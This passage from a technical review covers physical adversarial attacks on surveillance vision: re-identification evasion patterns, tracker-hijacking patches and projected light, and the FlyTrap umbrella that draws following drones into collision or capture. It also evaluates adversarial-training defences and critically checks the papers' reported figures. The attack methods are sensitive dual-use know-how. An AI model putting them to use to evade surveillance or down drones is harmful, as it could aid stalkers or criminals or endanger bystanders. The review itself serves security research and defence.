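Pictures $x_o$ and $x_+$ come from the same camera, and $x_-$ comes from another. The first term reduces the similarity between pictures from different cameras. The second keeps pictures from the same camera similar, so that the pattern has much the same effect wherever the wearer stands in that camera's view. An operator should therefore still be able to find the wearer in other footage from the same camera. To impersonate a target, the attacker adds a term that raises the similarity between pictures of the wearer and pictures of the target.

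The attacker needs the network's weights and pictures of the wearer taken from each surveillance camera's position. The paper doesn't test what happens if the operator moves or adds a camera, and it leaves attacks on unknown networks to future work.

Wang and colleagues first tested the patterns digitally on 30 people they had filmed with three cameras on campus streets. They then printed patterns for five of these people and photographed the wearers at 14 marked positions, about 4 to 10 metres from the camera. Each search used one of these pictures as the query and a gallery containing 12 pictures of the wearer from the other cameras and pictures of hundreds of other people.

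| Share of searches whose top result is | Digital pattern | Printed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The wearer (evasion, lower is better for the attacker) | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| The chosen target (impersonation, higher is better for the attacker) | 78.4% or 68.7% | 47.1% |

The two digital impersonation figures are for targets from the campus dataset and from Market-1501. The printed tests used targets from both.

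According to the paper's summary, the pattern reduced rank-1 accuracy from 87.9% to 27.1%. But 87.9% is the network's accuracy on the whole campus dataset, and the detailed results imply that searches for the five wearers always succeeded without the pattern. With the pattern, accuracy in those results averages 25.7%, not 27.1%. These corrections make the attack look slightly stronger, but other features of the test make its strength less certain.

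Wang and colleagues ran 100 searches at each position, yet every position's rate is a multiple of 20%. Most likely, all searches for the same wearer at the same position gave the same result. If so, the test contains about 70 separate outcomes (five wearers at 14 positions) rather than 1,400.

The rates varied widely, from 0% at four positions to 80% at one. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to greater distance and larger angles, which make the pattern harder to see. Distance and angle can't fully explain the results, because the attack still worked well at the largest angle, where the rate was only 20%, and it worked better at the farthest position than at two nearer ones. Their paper also reports an average of 11.1% over nine positions, but those are the nine where the attack worked best.

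The effect lost in printing is clearer from the similarity scores. The digital pattern lowered the average similarity between the wearer's pictures from about 0.88 to 0.48, while the printed one lowered it by only 0.14, to 0.69. This drop, about a third as large, still stopped most matches in the printed test because the gallery contained so many other people. In a gallery of only a few dozen, fewer other people would have scored above 0.69, so the printed pattern would probably have done worse.

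### A patch that creates a second box

*PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a printed patch that makes the detector draw a false box overlapping the wearer's real one. As in the F&F attack, the false box can then take over the number the tracker assigned to the wearer.

To create the false box, the attacker minimises a box loss over $N$ attacked people:

$$L_{\text{box}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{w_i}{W}+\frac{h_i}{H}\right)+1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{IoU}(P_i,T_i)$$

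Here $w_i$ and $h_i$ are the width and height of the box around person $i$, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the frame. The first sum shrinks the person's box. The second makes the patch's box $P_i$ overlap the person's box $T_i$ more closely. Another loss lowers the detector's confidence in the person. That should help against ByteTrack, which matches high-confidence boxes first and so may assign a track to the false box before the real one. The training also uses EOT and the smoothness penalty.

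Long and colleagues first pasted the patches onto people in benchmark videos. The table shows their results for ByteTrack. The "overall" score is the average loss of MOTA and IDF1, divided by the share of boxes attacked. The "identity" score is the number of identity switches relative to a maximum set by the length of the video. Two rows show patterns that other researchers designed only to hide people from detectors.

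| Attack | Overall, MOT17 | Identity, MOT17 | Overall, MOT20 | Identity, MOT20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector-evading clothing pattern | 42.2 | 6.0 | 32.0 | 3.2 |
| Detector-evading patch | 61.4 | 7.4 | 41.3 | 6.8 |
| Tracker hijacking | 8.4 | 25.4 | 15.9 | 27.0 |
| Tracklet-Switch | 21.0 | 42.3 | 26.6 | 64.2 |
| PapMOT | 94.6 | 79.5 | 58.5 | 53.9 |

The overall score of 94.6, which the paper calls a success rate, corresponds to an average loss of 47.3 points in MOTA and IDF1, because half of the boxes carried a patch. It isn't the percentage of attacks that succeeded. PapMOT had an advantage on MOT17 because Long and colleagues used videos from that dataset to design the patch. On MOT20, which they didn't use, Tracklet-Switch caused more identity switches than PapMOT. It does so with faint changes, whereas the PapMOT patch covers a large part of the person.

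The detector-evading patterns caused few identity switches, but this doesn't mean that the tracker followed their wearers correctly, because a person the detector never finds has no identity number to switch. The patterns' high overall scores show that the tracker was losing people or adding false ones. The box loss distinguishes PapMOT from these patterns. When Long and colleagues removed it, the identity score on MOT17 fell from 79.5 to 7.2, about the same as for the detector-evading patches.

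The physical evidence consists of video demonstrations, with no success rate given. In one video, a person carries a patch covering about 30% of their body, and the identity number the tracker assigned them changes within 30 frames. In another, two people cross and the tracker gives one of them two numbers at once. In a third, the tracker treats a stationary patch as a person, and someone who passes behind it changes from number 2 to number 1. If number 1 had belonged to the patch, the tracker transferred an object's identity to a person.

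These patches were designed for FairMOT, so fooling ByteTrack's detector at all shows some transfer. The researchers also tested plain white, plain black and photographic boards of the same size, and the tracker kept the person's ID number throughout. This comparison is useful because a large board might have confused the tracker just by covering part of the body.

The patches worked only at distances of about 0.8 to 4.1 metres, and generally only when they were within 15° of facing the camera directly, although one worked up to 30°. Long and colleagues varied the angle by turning the person, not by raising the camera. A camera three metres up points down at about 25° to view a chest-high patch four metres away. The woman on the concourse would therefore be too far from most surveillance cameras or at too steep an angle to them.

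### Steering a tracker with projected light

A projector can change its pattern as the scene changes, whereas a print has to work in every view. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) presents AttrackZone, which uses projected light to steer a Siamese single-object tracker. In a "move-out" attack, the projection moves the tracker's box off a person who is entering a protected area. In a "move-in" attack, it moves the box into the area to set off a false alarm.

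The attacker needs to know where the camera is and to have a second camera with a similar view. Depth measurements of the scene show which surfaces can hold a projected pattern, since sky and glass can't. The attacker then computes a light pattern for those surfaces that shifts the peak of the tracker's score map towards a chosen location. A projector can only add light, so it can't reproduce the parts of a digital perturbation that darken the picture. Daylight easily overpowers a projection, so the attack is mostly limited to night and dim places.

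Muller and colleagues count an attack as successful if the tracker's box moves in or out as intended. Their attacks succeeded on average 95.5% of the time on the trackers' own test videos, 91.1% in a driving simulator, and between 80.8% and 89% in the real world, depending on whether they prepared the attack beforehand or computed it live. The 92% in the paper's summary combines digital and physical tests, so it isn't the rate for projected light alone.

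Successful attacks took between 0.3 and 3 seconds on average. They changed each pixel by less than 5.86% on average, but 63–82% of the surroundings had to be suitable for projection. Lighting that much of a scene takes more preparation than wearing a printed shirt, and someone nearby might notice the light even if each pixel changes only slightly.

Muller and colleagues say that their attack, AttrackZone, also works on variants of the Siamese tracker for which they computed it. This is a surprisingly good result, because Guo and colleagues found that SPARK's changes to the video usually transferred poorly between closely related Siamese trackers. AttrackZone may transfer better because it spreads its pattern over much of the scene and recomputes it for each situation. But both studies attacked trackers of the SiamRPN family, so the AttrackZone result is little evidence of how the attack would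 perform against transformer trackers. A detector can also still detect the person during the attack, so a system that regularly searches the whole picture could find them again.

### How large is the gap?

The physical result was worse in each of the two studies that allow a direct comparison.

| Study | Measure | Digital or simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| advPattern | Wearer not found first | 95.8% | 72.9% |
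| advPattern | Target found first | 78.4% or 68.7% | 47.1% |
| AttrackZone | Box moved as intended | 95.5% and 91.1% | 80.8–89% |
| Wiyatno and Xu | Tracker captured by the poster | Measured only by overlap | 71% stationary, 33% following |
| PapMOT | Identity and tracking scores | 53.9–94.6 against ByteTrack on MOT17 and MOT20 | Demonstrations only |

AttrackZone lost between 2 and 15 percentage points, depending on the figures compared, while advPattern lost 22 to 31. This fits the difference in method, since Muller and colleagues computed each pattern for the scene in front of them, while Wang and colleagues had to fix theirs before printing. But the studies attacked different systems and defined success differently, so this is only weak evidence that projected light works better than print.

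The physical test conditions also favoured the attacks in some ways. The advPattern wearers stood at marked positions, and Wiyatno and Xu used steady indoor light and corrected the colours. Their result dropped from 71% to 33% when the camera started to move, which suggests that such results are sensitive to test conditions. In a walking crowd, motion blur and other people would also obscure the pattern, and none of these studies measured their combined effect.

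Bagley and colleagues say that researchers usually test physical patches only in a limited, qualitative way because making and testing them repeatably takes so much work. For their own detector tests, they used life-sized cardboard figures and a screen so they could change one condition at a time. The same approach could show whether a patch fails because of distance or angle, but not whether a tracker would recover, because the cardboard figures don't walk.

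### Cameras that also detect heat

Some surveillance systems combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one, which records the heat that people and objects give off. A printed pattern that is striking in visible light may barely appear in the thermal image, because the ink and the surrounding cloth are at nearly the same temperature. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore warn that results from ordinary cameras may not apply to systems with both sensors.

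A garment meant to fool both visible and infrared sensors has to satisfy the physical constraints of each. Dela Cruz and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that a single patch can fool visible and infrared detectors at the same time. They also describe clothing that the wearer can activate with heat. A system might pass a test while the garment is inactive and fail when the wearer activates it. Their survey gives no success rates for these garments and doesn't show that one has made a tracker lose a person or swap an identity.

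How much a second sensor helps depends on how the system combines the two cameras' detections. Suppose a garment hides its wearer from the visible camera in 70% of frames and from the thermal camera in 60%, and that these failures are independent. If the system keeps anyone whom either camera detects, the garment works in only 42% of frames ($0.7\times0.6$). But if both cameras must detect a person, it works in 88% ($1-0.3\times0.4$), which makes the system easier to fool than the visible camera alone. In practice the failures are unlikely to be independent, since distance and occlusion affect both cameras.

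## Misleading a drone that follows a person

A drone that follows a person steers by its tracker's bounding box, so an attack that fools the tracker also moves the aircraft. With a fixed camera, the same kind of error results in a wrong record or a false alarm. *FlyTrap*, which Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, uses a patterned umbrella to make the box shrink, which causes the drone to fly towards the person holding the umbrella.

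### How the drone keeps its distance

The operator marks a person on the controller's screen, and a single-object tracker keeps a box around them in the video. Control software turns the drone or changes its height to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. A separate inner loop in the flight controller carries out the software's commands and keeps the aircraft stable.

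The most common design therefore judges distance by the size of the box. In a simple camera model, an object of length $s$ at distance $d$ covers

$$p=\frac{f s}{d}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose a drone is following the woman from the concourse, now outdoors, at 12 metres, and her box is 100 pixels tall. If she walks on to 24 metres, the box shrinks to 50 pixels, and the drone moves forward until it measures 100 again. But if an attack makes the tracker draw a 50-pixel box while she stands still at 12 metres, the drone moves forward just the same.

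The earlier cooling-shrinking attack also shrank a tracker's box, but it was meant to make the tracker lose the target. Xie and colleagues argue that making a drone lose its target achieves little, because the operator can select the person again. A drone that comes close can be caught in a net, hit, or exposed to short-range attacks on its sensors.

### From a smaller box to a shorter distance

Let the woman's height be $s_h$, the umbrella's length $s_u$ and the drone's starting distance $d_0$. Her box is at first $f s_h/d_0$ pixels tall. After she opens the umbrella, the tracker's box covers only a fraction $r$ of the umbrella's length, so at distance $d$ it is $r f s_u/d$ pixels tall. The drone stops when this equals the original size:

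$$\frac{r f s_u}{d}=\frac{f s_h}{d_0}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=\lambda\, r\, d_0,\qquad \lambda=\frac{s_u}{s_h}$$

The drone starts at 12 metres and stops at 6 metres if the umbrella is as long as the woman is tall ($\lambda=1$) and the box is half as long as the umbrella ($r=0.5$).

The paper is inconsistent about $r$, however. It defines this "shrink rate" as the area of the box divided by the visible area of the umbrella, but its proof multiplies a length by $r$. It also calls $\lambda$ an area ratio in the theorem but uses it as a ratio of lengths in the proof. If $r$ is an area ratio of 0.5, each side of the box shrinks only to $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of its original length, and the drone stops at about 8.5 metres. For the drone to stop at 6 metres, the box would have to cover a quarter of the umbrella's area.

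This affects how the researchers interpret their digital scores, which use areas, but not the distances they measured in physical tests. They say that a box with at most half the umbrella's area would halve the tracking distance, but by their own geometry it would shorten the distance by only 29%.

### Why the box has to keep shrinking

Suppose the umbrella shows one small figure, half as long as the umbrella, and the tracker locks onto it. At 12 metres the figure is 50 pixels tall in the picture. It grows as the drone approaches, reaching 100 pixels at 6 metres. The tracker's box is then back to its original size, so the drone stops.

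The drone comes closer only if the tracker moves its box to something smaller. A drone that starts 12 metres away will approach to 3 metres if the tracker locks onto a detail a quarter as long as the umbrella, and to half a metre if the detail is only about 4% as long. The camera can't resolve a detail that small from far away, so another part of the pattern has to draw the drone closer first.

Xie and colleagues therefore compute the pattern for the drone's whole simulated approach, a method they call progressive distance-pulling. They enlarge each training picture in steps to simulate the approach and draw a three-dimensional model of the umbrella into it at each distance. The optimisation pushes the tracker's box towards a small area at the umbrella's centre in all these pictures at once. It also raises the tracker's confidence, since the control software ignores uncertain results. As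 in other physical attacks, the calculation averages over random changes in angle and colour (expectation over transformations).

A pattern computed for one tracker without this simulation contained a shape like a standing person, and the tracker stayed on that shape at every distance. The progressive pattern for the same tracker contained a series of structures, and the tracker's bounding box settled on a smaller part of the pattern as the camera approached.

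The shrinking box also helps the attack last, because the tracker's search area shrinks with it and covers less of the surroundings. In one edited video, the tracker stayed on the pattern even when another person walked close past the umbrella.

### Tests on recorded video

For the first tests, which involved no flight control, Xie and colleagues used a drone to film four people opening umbrellas, then digitally added the patterns to the umbrellas in the footage. They attacked the transformer tracker MixFormer and three SiamRPN trackers with different underlying networks.

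A frame counts as a success if the box lies inside the umbrella, is small enough and has a high enough confidence score. The researchers vary the size and confidence limits from 0.1 to 0.9 and average the results. The scores below are therefore useful for comparing patterns, but they don't measure the share of attacks that would bring a drone close. The photograph shows the tracked person at the size that worked best. The fixed pattern is the one computed without the simulated approach.

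| Tracker | Photograph | Fixed pattern | Progressive pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

The simulated approach clearly helps, but the paper's claim that its attack consistently beats the photograph is wrong for the AlexNet tracker. On average, the photograph did slightly better than the fixed pattern, but it suits only one person and place. When both were new, the photograph's average fell to 12.6%, while the progressive pattern still averaged 34.0%.

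The researchers also had some of the patterns printed on real umbrellas, filmed them with a phone at set distances and ran the trackers on the recordings. As the phone came closer, the progressive patterns made the trackers' box relatively smaller, as intended, while the shrink rate for the fixed patterns stayed about the same.

The *FlyTrap* conference slides report that the attack works well up to 20 metres and might extend to 30 or 40. The standard for the longer range is lenient, because the slides count any shrink rate below 1.0 as a success. A box only slightly smaller than the umbrella would hardly move the drone if the umbrella were as long as the person is tall.

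### A drone carried by hand

For the second test, Xie and colleagues built a drone with its own camera, computer and tracking software. An operator carried the drone forward, rather than flying it, until the tracking box on the umbrella was as large as the box on the person had been at the start. At that point, the control software would have stopped the drone.

The researchers began from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. The fixed patterns brought the drone within 6 metres in every trial for three of the trackers and in six out of seven trials for the MobileNet tracker. No fixed pattern brought it within 0.5 metres. The researchers tested progressive patterns on MixFormer and the ResNet tracker, and these brought the drone to 0.5 metres in every trial.

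The same trackers gave 0% without the progressive design and 100% with it, which is good evidence that the box has to keep shrinking. The paper also reports 100% for coming within 9 metres, the range it gives for a net gun. That figure is less informative because, if the seven starting distances were a metre apart, four of them were already within 9 metres.

The slides present the 0.5-metre result as the attack pulling in an "autonomous tracking drone", although a person was moving the drone. A real flight adds wind, vibration and delays between capturing an image and moving in response. Momentum could carry a drone past its stopping point and make a collision more likely, or movement could blur the pattern and weaken the attack, as it seems to have done with Wiyatno and Xu's posters.

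The conditions also favored the attacker, who had the trackers' weights and used the same person and place as in the training videos. Seven successes in seven attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%.

### Flights with commercial drones

In the third test, the researchers flew three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without access to their tracking software. Each drone made ten flights against the umbrella. An observer walking alongside used markers on the ground to measure the horizontal distance, which the researchers combined with the drone's height.

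| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m (collision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

The two small drones started within the distances marked with dashes. With ten flights per drone, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so the gap between the Neo and the HoverAir could easily be due to chance.

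The Mini 4 Pro's controller displays the tracking box, and a screen recording provides direct evidence of the mechanism by showing the box jump to a small part of the pattern. The drone then flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5 metres per second. In another demonstration, the researchers caught the drone with a net.

As a check, the researchers repeated the tests with a plain black umbrella, and none of the drones reacted in ten attempts, so covering the person was not enough to cause the approach. A printed photograph of a person would have been a more informative comparison, but they didn't report flights with one. The umbrella that worked on all three drones carries the human-like shape, so the drones may have followed a picture of a smaller person. That would still be a serious weakness, but it would depend less on flaws in a particular network.

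### Why the larger drone did not collide

The starting distances explain part of the difference between the Mini 4 Pro's 0% and the other two results. By the formula, a drone that starts at 2 metres reaches 0.5 metres when $\lambda r$ is 0.25, while one that starts at 12 metres gets that close only when $\lambda r$ falls to 0.04. The umbrella in these flights had a fixed pattern, and fixed patterns never brought the hand-carried drone within 0.5 metres either.

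Distance can't fully explain the results. The Mini 4 Pro halved its distance to the person in only three of ten flights, while the Neo closed at least three quarters of the distance in six and the HoverAir in eight. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two light drones lack the tracking-state checks of more advanced models, and so fly at high speed after a person who appears to have shrunk.

Obstacle sensors may also matter. DJI says the Mini 4 Pro can sense obstacles in every direction, but that the Neo "does not support obstacle avoidance". The HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors either, according to DC Rainmaker's review *DJI Neo vs The Gauntlet* (2024). In that review, the Neo crashed repeatedly while following a runner and a cyclist, without any attack. The drones in the attack flights differed in starting distance, sensors and software all at once, so those flights can't show which of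 these differences mattered.

### Weak transfer between trackers

Only the printed umbrella with the fixed pattern for MixFormer worked on the commercial drones. The progressive design, which made a big difference in the hand-carried test, has therefore not been shown to work on them.

Tests on recorded videos had given similar results. When Xie and colleagues tried each pattern on the trackers it wasn't computed for, the fixed patterns scored an average of 13.1% and the progressive ones 4.0%. The fixed pattern computed for MixFormer scored highest, at 18.2%. A shape that resembles a person probably attracts many trackers because they have all learned to follow people, while a finely tuned progressive pattern depends on the details of one network.

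The researchers also suggest that patterns computed on transformers transfer better than those computed on convolutional networks. They can't tell from their tests whether this is true, because MixFormer was the only transformer they tested and its pattern was also the one that looked human.

An attacker would need a copy of a commercial drone's tracker to produce the progressive effect on it. Xie and colleagues consider this feasible, since anyone can buy the same drone and try to extract its software, but they didn't try it themselves. They also mention existing black-box methods that could improve transfer. Those methods would need many test results from the drone, which would be slow to collect in real flights.

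### Protective and harmful uses

According to UC Irvine (2026), such an attack could help criminals escape police drones and could hamper border patrol drones. It could also help people whom stalkers follow with drones. The paper adds that a captured drone can help identify its pilot, and that its flight logs may serve as evidence.

There is little evidence that the umbrella would protect someone from being followed. A person being stalked would have to carry it in advance and would seldom know which drone was following them. If it worked on a small drone, the drone might fly into them, and the researchers report some high-speed collisions. The tests used three consumer drones, and police and border agencies may use quite different equipment. Xie says the team chose these models for their market share and advanced technology (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026).

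The researchers asked 200 people in the United States whether the umbrella would arouse suspicion. About 79% saw nothing abnormal in using an umbrella on a dry day, and only ten people picked this umbrella as the most suspicious of nine. But they watched a video of somebody holding an umbrella in a crowd, and someone pointing one at a police drone would probably attract more attention.

### The manufacturers' response

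Xie and colleagues told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness before publishing. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, asked DJI for comment and reported no reply. DJI later confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, declined to discuss the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes". That answer doesn't address stalking or police work, and the article mentions neither a fix nor a reply from HoverAir.

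DroneXL doubts a simple software patch would be enough, because the drone is working as designed. It suggests drones should check the camera's images against other sensors before acting on them, though this is difficult on light, cheap hardware. Measuring distance directly would help most, since it would show that the person had not moved away.

DJI has since added some of that hardware to its smallest line. The Neo 2 has all-round vision and a forward-facing LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and DJI says it can avoid obstacles while tracking from the front or the sides. The published flights used the original Neo, not the Neo 2. Obstacle sensing might prevent a collision but not the approach, because the Mini 4 Pro has it too and still came within 9 metres in six flights out of ten.

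## Training and image-cleaning defences

A defender can retrain the network so that small changes to an image no longer move its embedding far, or clean each image before the network receives it. Both approaches are easy to overrate, because a defence may do very well against perturbations that predate it and then fail when an attacker computes new ones against it.

### Retraining on attacked images

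Bai and colleagues followed their distance attack with an early form of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. They first trained a network in the usual way, then used it to attack the training set, with each training image in turn as the query. Finally, they trained a new network on the attacked and clean images together.

One attacked Market-1501 gallery had cut the ordinary ResNet-50's mAP to 0.367%. The retrained network reached 74.14% on the same gallery, and its mAP on clean images fell only from 77.52% to 76.69%. On galleries attacked through the other three basic networks, its mAP was between 70.46% and 72.65%. A second ResNet-50, which used a triplet loss, had a larger drop in clean mAP, from 67.86% to 59.87%.

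However, Bai and colleagues computed all these galleries through the original, undefended networks, so they tested the retrained network only against an attacker who doesn't have its weights. In the earlier weighted-sum example, the old perturbation would do almost nothing if retraining reversed the signs of half the weights. But an attacker with the new weights could match the new signs and get the full shift. The network would pass the test on the old gallery without becoming any more robust.

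Retraining by this method seems to have given a ResNet-50 little protection against attacks on the defended network itself. Zhou and colleagues report that the furthest-negative attack left it with an mAP of 0.30%, compared with 0.20% for an undefended network. These attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 instead of 5, so the network might do a little better at the original limit. The retraining is still useful against an attacker who can only build perturbations on ordinary networks.

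### Attacking the network as it learns

Online adversarial training addresses this problem by computing new attacks throughout training, always against the current weights. In its general form, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the training loss for picture $x$, and $\delta$ is a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. The inner step finds a perturbation that increases the loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Re-ID researchers usually change the inner step to attack distances between image features, but keep the ordinary classification and triplet losses in the outer step.

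Bouniot and colleagues introduced a version of adversarial training for re-ID in 2020, along with their attacks. A later method, DAS (2024), varies the attack strength during training.

### How DDDefense-ReID trains a network

Zhou and colleagues presented another version at the 2026 AAAI conference and named its code DDDefense-ReID. The method is designed to correct two biases in the training data: some people appear in many more pictures than others, and many pictures of the same person are near-duplicates from one stretch of video.

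Adversarial training seems to make the network's accuracy more uneven across people. With ordinary training on Market-1501, mAP per person averaged 84.13%, with a standard deviation of 18.78 points. With standard adversarial training, the average fell to 66.10% and the standard deviation rose to 23.40 points.

To balance the data, Zhou and colleagues train a diffusion model, which generates pictures from random noise, to draw the people in the training set. The model adds pictures of people who have too few. If one camera took too large a share of a person's pictures, the model adds some in the style of the other cameras. The result is only slightly more even, since the standard deviation for the full method is still 22.74 points.

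The network then trains on small batches of pictures. For each batch, the method runs eight steps of the furthest-negative attack with a limit of 5/255, then changes the strength of the perturbation at random. If $\hat x$ is the attacked version of picture $x$, the network trains on

$$x^{adv}=x+\gamma(1-\omega)(\hat x-x)$$

This rearranges their formula. With $\gamma$ at 1.5 and $\omega$ drawn between 0.3 and 0.8, the final perturbation is 0.3 to 1.05 times its original strength. Training therefore includes many weak attacks and none much above 5/255, although the tests use 8/255 and 10/255. The method also moves about 1% of the picture's label to the person the attack pulls the picture towards.

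Two further components are meant to help the defence handle unfamiliar attacks and people. The first is a discriminator that learns to tell the embeddings of attacked pictures from those of clean ones, while the re-ID network learns to make them indistinguishable. The second is meta-learning, which Subramanyam had used to train an attack. The method makes a trial update on three quarters of the batch, measures the loss on the remaining quarter, and uses the losses from both parts for the real update.

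Zhou and colleagues also argue that adversarial training stores part of a model's robustness in the classifier, the layer that a re-ID system discards after training. To test this, they took a robust ResNet-50 and retrained only its classifier on clean pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy under attack fell from 53.1% to 50.2%. They call this drop significant, but its small size suggests that the other layers hold most of the robustness.

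### How much robustness the training adds

This table shows the mAP of a ResNet-50 on Market-1501. All the attacks change the query by up to 8/255 per pixel value in 16 steps. The last column gives training time in seconds per epoch (one pass through the training set), where Zhou and colleagues report it.

| Defence | Clean | Furthest-negative | Self-metric | Iterative distance attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
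| None | 78.49% | 0.20% | 0.27% | 1.25% | 21 |
| Fewer colour levels, then smoothing | 77.22% | 1.33% | 6.98% | 6.31% | – |
| One-off retraining (2019) | 76.85% | 0.30% | 0.45% | 1.41% | – |
| Online training (2020) | 69.69% | 8.57% | 22.85% | 17.97% | – |
| DAS (2024) | 69.79% | 12.70% | 32.14% | 22.33% | – |
| Online training, new implementation | 67.20% | 28.38% | 45.38% | 33.97% | 329 |
| DDDefense-ReID | 68.50% | 31.99% | 50.13% | 37.61% | 546 |

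DDDefense-ReID has the best results under attack, but most of its lead over DAS probably doesn't come from its new components. Zhou and colleagues copied the results for the older defences from the DAS paper and ran only the last two rows of their results table themselves. Under the furthest-negative attack, their online training reached 28.38% without the new components, and adding them raised this by 3.6 points. They report the best of three runs for each setting, which makes small differences harder to trust.

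Zhou and colleagues also varied the batch size, and halving it helped almost as much as all their additions. With 32 pictures per batch instead of 64, their plain online training reached an mAP of 30.72% under the furthest-negative attack. Its rank-1 accuracy was 55.88%, slightly above the full method's 55.17% with batches of 64. With batches of 32, the full method reached an mAP of 33.43%, so the additions do seem to help a little.

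On Market-1501, the defence lowers clean rank-1 accuracy from 92.01% to 88.21%, a drop an operator would notice but might accept. The furthest-negative attack still makes almost half of searches return the wrong person first. Clean performance drops much more on other datasets. On MSMT-17, clean mAP falls from 48.10% to 23.38%, and the furthest-negative attack reduces it further to 10.58%. On CUHK03, clean mAP falls from 42.98% to 23.99%, and the attack reduces it to 6.05%.

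Training for the full 120 epochs takes about 41 minutes without a defence, 11 hours with plain online training and 18 hours with DDDefense-ReID. Zhou and colleagues describe the last two times as comparable, though DDDefense-ReID takes about two thirds longer. It doesn't slow down searching, because the finished network has the same structure as one trained without a defence.

#### Unseen attacks and unseen people

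DDDefense-ReID trains only on the furthest-negative attack. The other two attacks in the table are new to it but not very different, since all three follow the gradient of a distance. The attack used in training was also the most damaging of the three. A better test would use another kind of attack, or one designed to defeat this defence.

Another result does suggest that robustness carries over between kinds of attack. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary classification attacks, which do relatively little damage to a re-ID search. Under the furthest-negative attack, this network had an mAP of 26.18%, only about two points lower than the network trained on distance attacks.

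Re-ID networks are always tested on people who were not in the training data, but the Market-1501 test images come from the same cameras as its training images. Training on one dataset and searching another is a harder test.

| Trained on, tested on | Defence | Clean mAP | Furthest-negative mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID | None | 15.08% | 0.15% |
| Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID | Online training | 16.51% | 4.47% |
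| Market-1501, DukeMTMC-reID | DDDefense-ReID | 19.07% | 6.17% |
| DukeMTMC-reID, Market-1501 | None | 25.18% | 0.31% |
| DukeMTMC-reID, Market-1501 | Online training | 19.54% | 6.27% |
| DukeMTMC-reID, Market-1501 | DDDefense-ReID | 21.87% | 7.87% |

DDDefense-ReID keeps about a third of its clean mAP in these tests, compared with 47% when it trains and searches on Market-1501. It outperforms plain online training in every test, but its mAP of 6% to 8% under attack would be of little use to an operator at a new site.

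#### Perturbations from another network

The defence works far better when the attacker doesn't have the defended network's weights. Zhou and colleagues computed perturbations on six undefended networks and used them against the defended ResNet-50 on Market-1501. Its mAP stayed between 62.5% and 67.3%, compared with 68.50% on clean images. With plain online training, mAP was only slightly lower, between 60.4% and 65.6%.

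None of the six surrogates was adversarially trained. An attacker who expected the defence could train a surrogate the same way, and perturbations made with that surrogate might transfer better. The results don't cover this case.

### Defending against universal attackers

Yang, Weng and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Person Re-identification by Defending Against Universal Attackers*, train against an attack that needs no computation for each new picture. The attack first applies a colour change $f$, then adds a fixed pattern $\delta$:

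$$\tilde x=f(x)+\delta$$

The colour change shifts each shade to a nearby one in the same way across the whole picture, much as a different camera might. Together, the colour change and the fixed pattern alter any pixel value by at most 8/255. They complement each other because the colour change transfers better to new architectures and the fixed pattern to new datasets.

MetaDefense trains the network on clean and attacked images from two datasets, one of real people and the other the computer-generated PersonX. It makes a trial update using the real images, measures the updated network's loss on the generated ones, and then uses the losses from both datasets for the final update. This should discourage the network from learning a defence that works for only one dataset.

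They defended IDE, the plain re-ID classifier from the earlier transfer tests. The table gives its mAP on Market-1501.

| Attack | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 75.5% |
| Colour change and fixed pattern | 0.4% | 31.7% |
| Older fixed pattern | 3.6% | 49.3% |
| Self-metric | 0.2% | 50.2% |
| Mis-ranking | 19.2% | 72.1% |

Yang and colleagues appear to have computed the attacks on undefended networks. If so, their results should be compared with the transfer tests above, where both forms of online training kept more than 60%, rather than with the DDDefense-ReID results, which look similar.

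The defended network also did worse when the perturbations came from an unfamiliar architecture. Yang and colleagues computed the colour change and fixed pattern on PCB, which embeds the body in strips. Against an undefended IDE, this attack was weaker than the one computed on IDE, leaving an mAP of 4.4% instead of 0.4%. Yet it damaged the defended network more than the IDE attack did, reducing its mAP to 16.9%. The network may have learned to recognise IDE's perturbations rather than becoming robust to small changes in general.

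Protection also weakened quickly above the limit used in training. Under the combined attack, the defended network's mAP was 53.1% at a limit of 4/255, 31.7% at 8/255 and 4.3% at 12/255. Yang and colleagues say that people begin to notice the change somewhere above 8/255, so an attacker willing to make a slightly more noticeable change could defeat the defence.

Most of the benefit came from the added data and how the training used it. Without PersonX or meta-learning, the defended network had an mAP of 10.2% under the combined attack. Mixing PersonX into the training data raised this to 21.3%, and using it for meta-learning raised it to 31.7%. Meta-learning with MSMT-17, a second dataset of real people, gave only 16.4%. Meta-learning increased the training time from 31 to 271 seconds per epoch. On DukeMTMC-reID, the clean mAP fell from 66.7% to 56.2%.

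### Colour, contours and resizing

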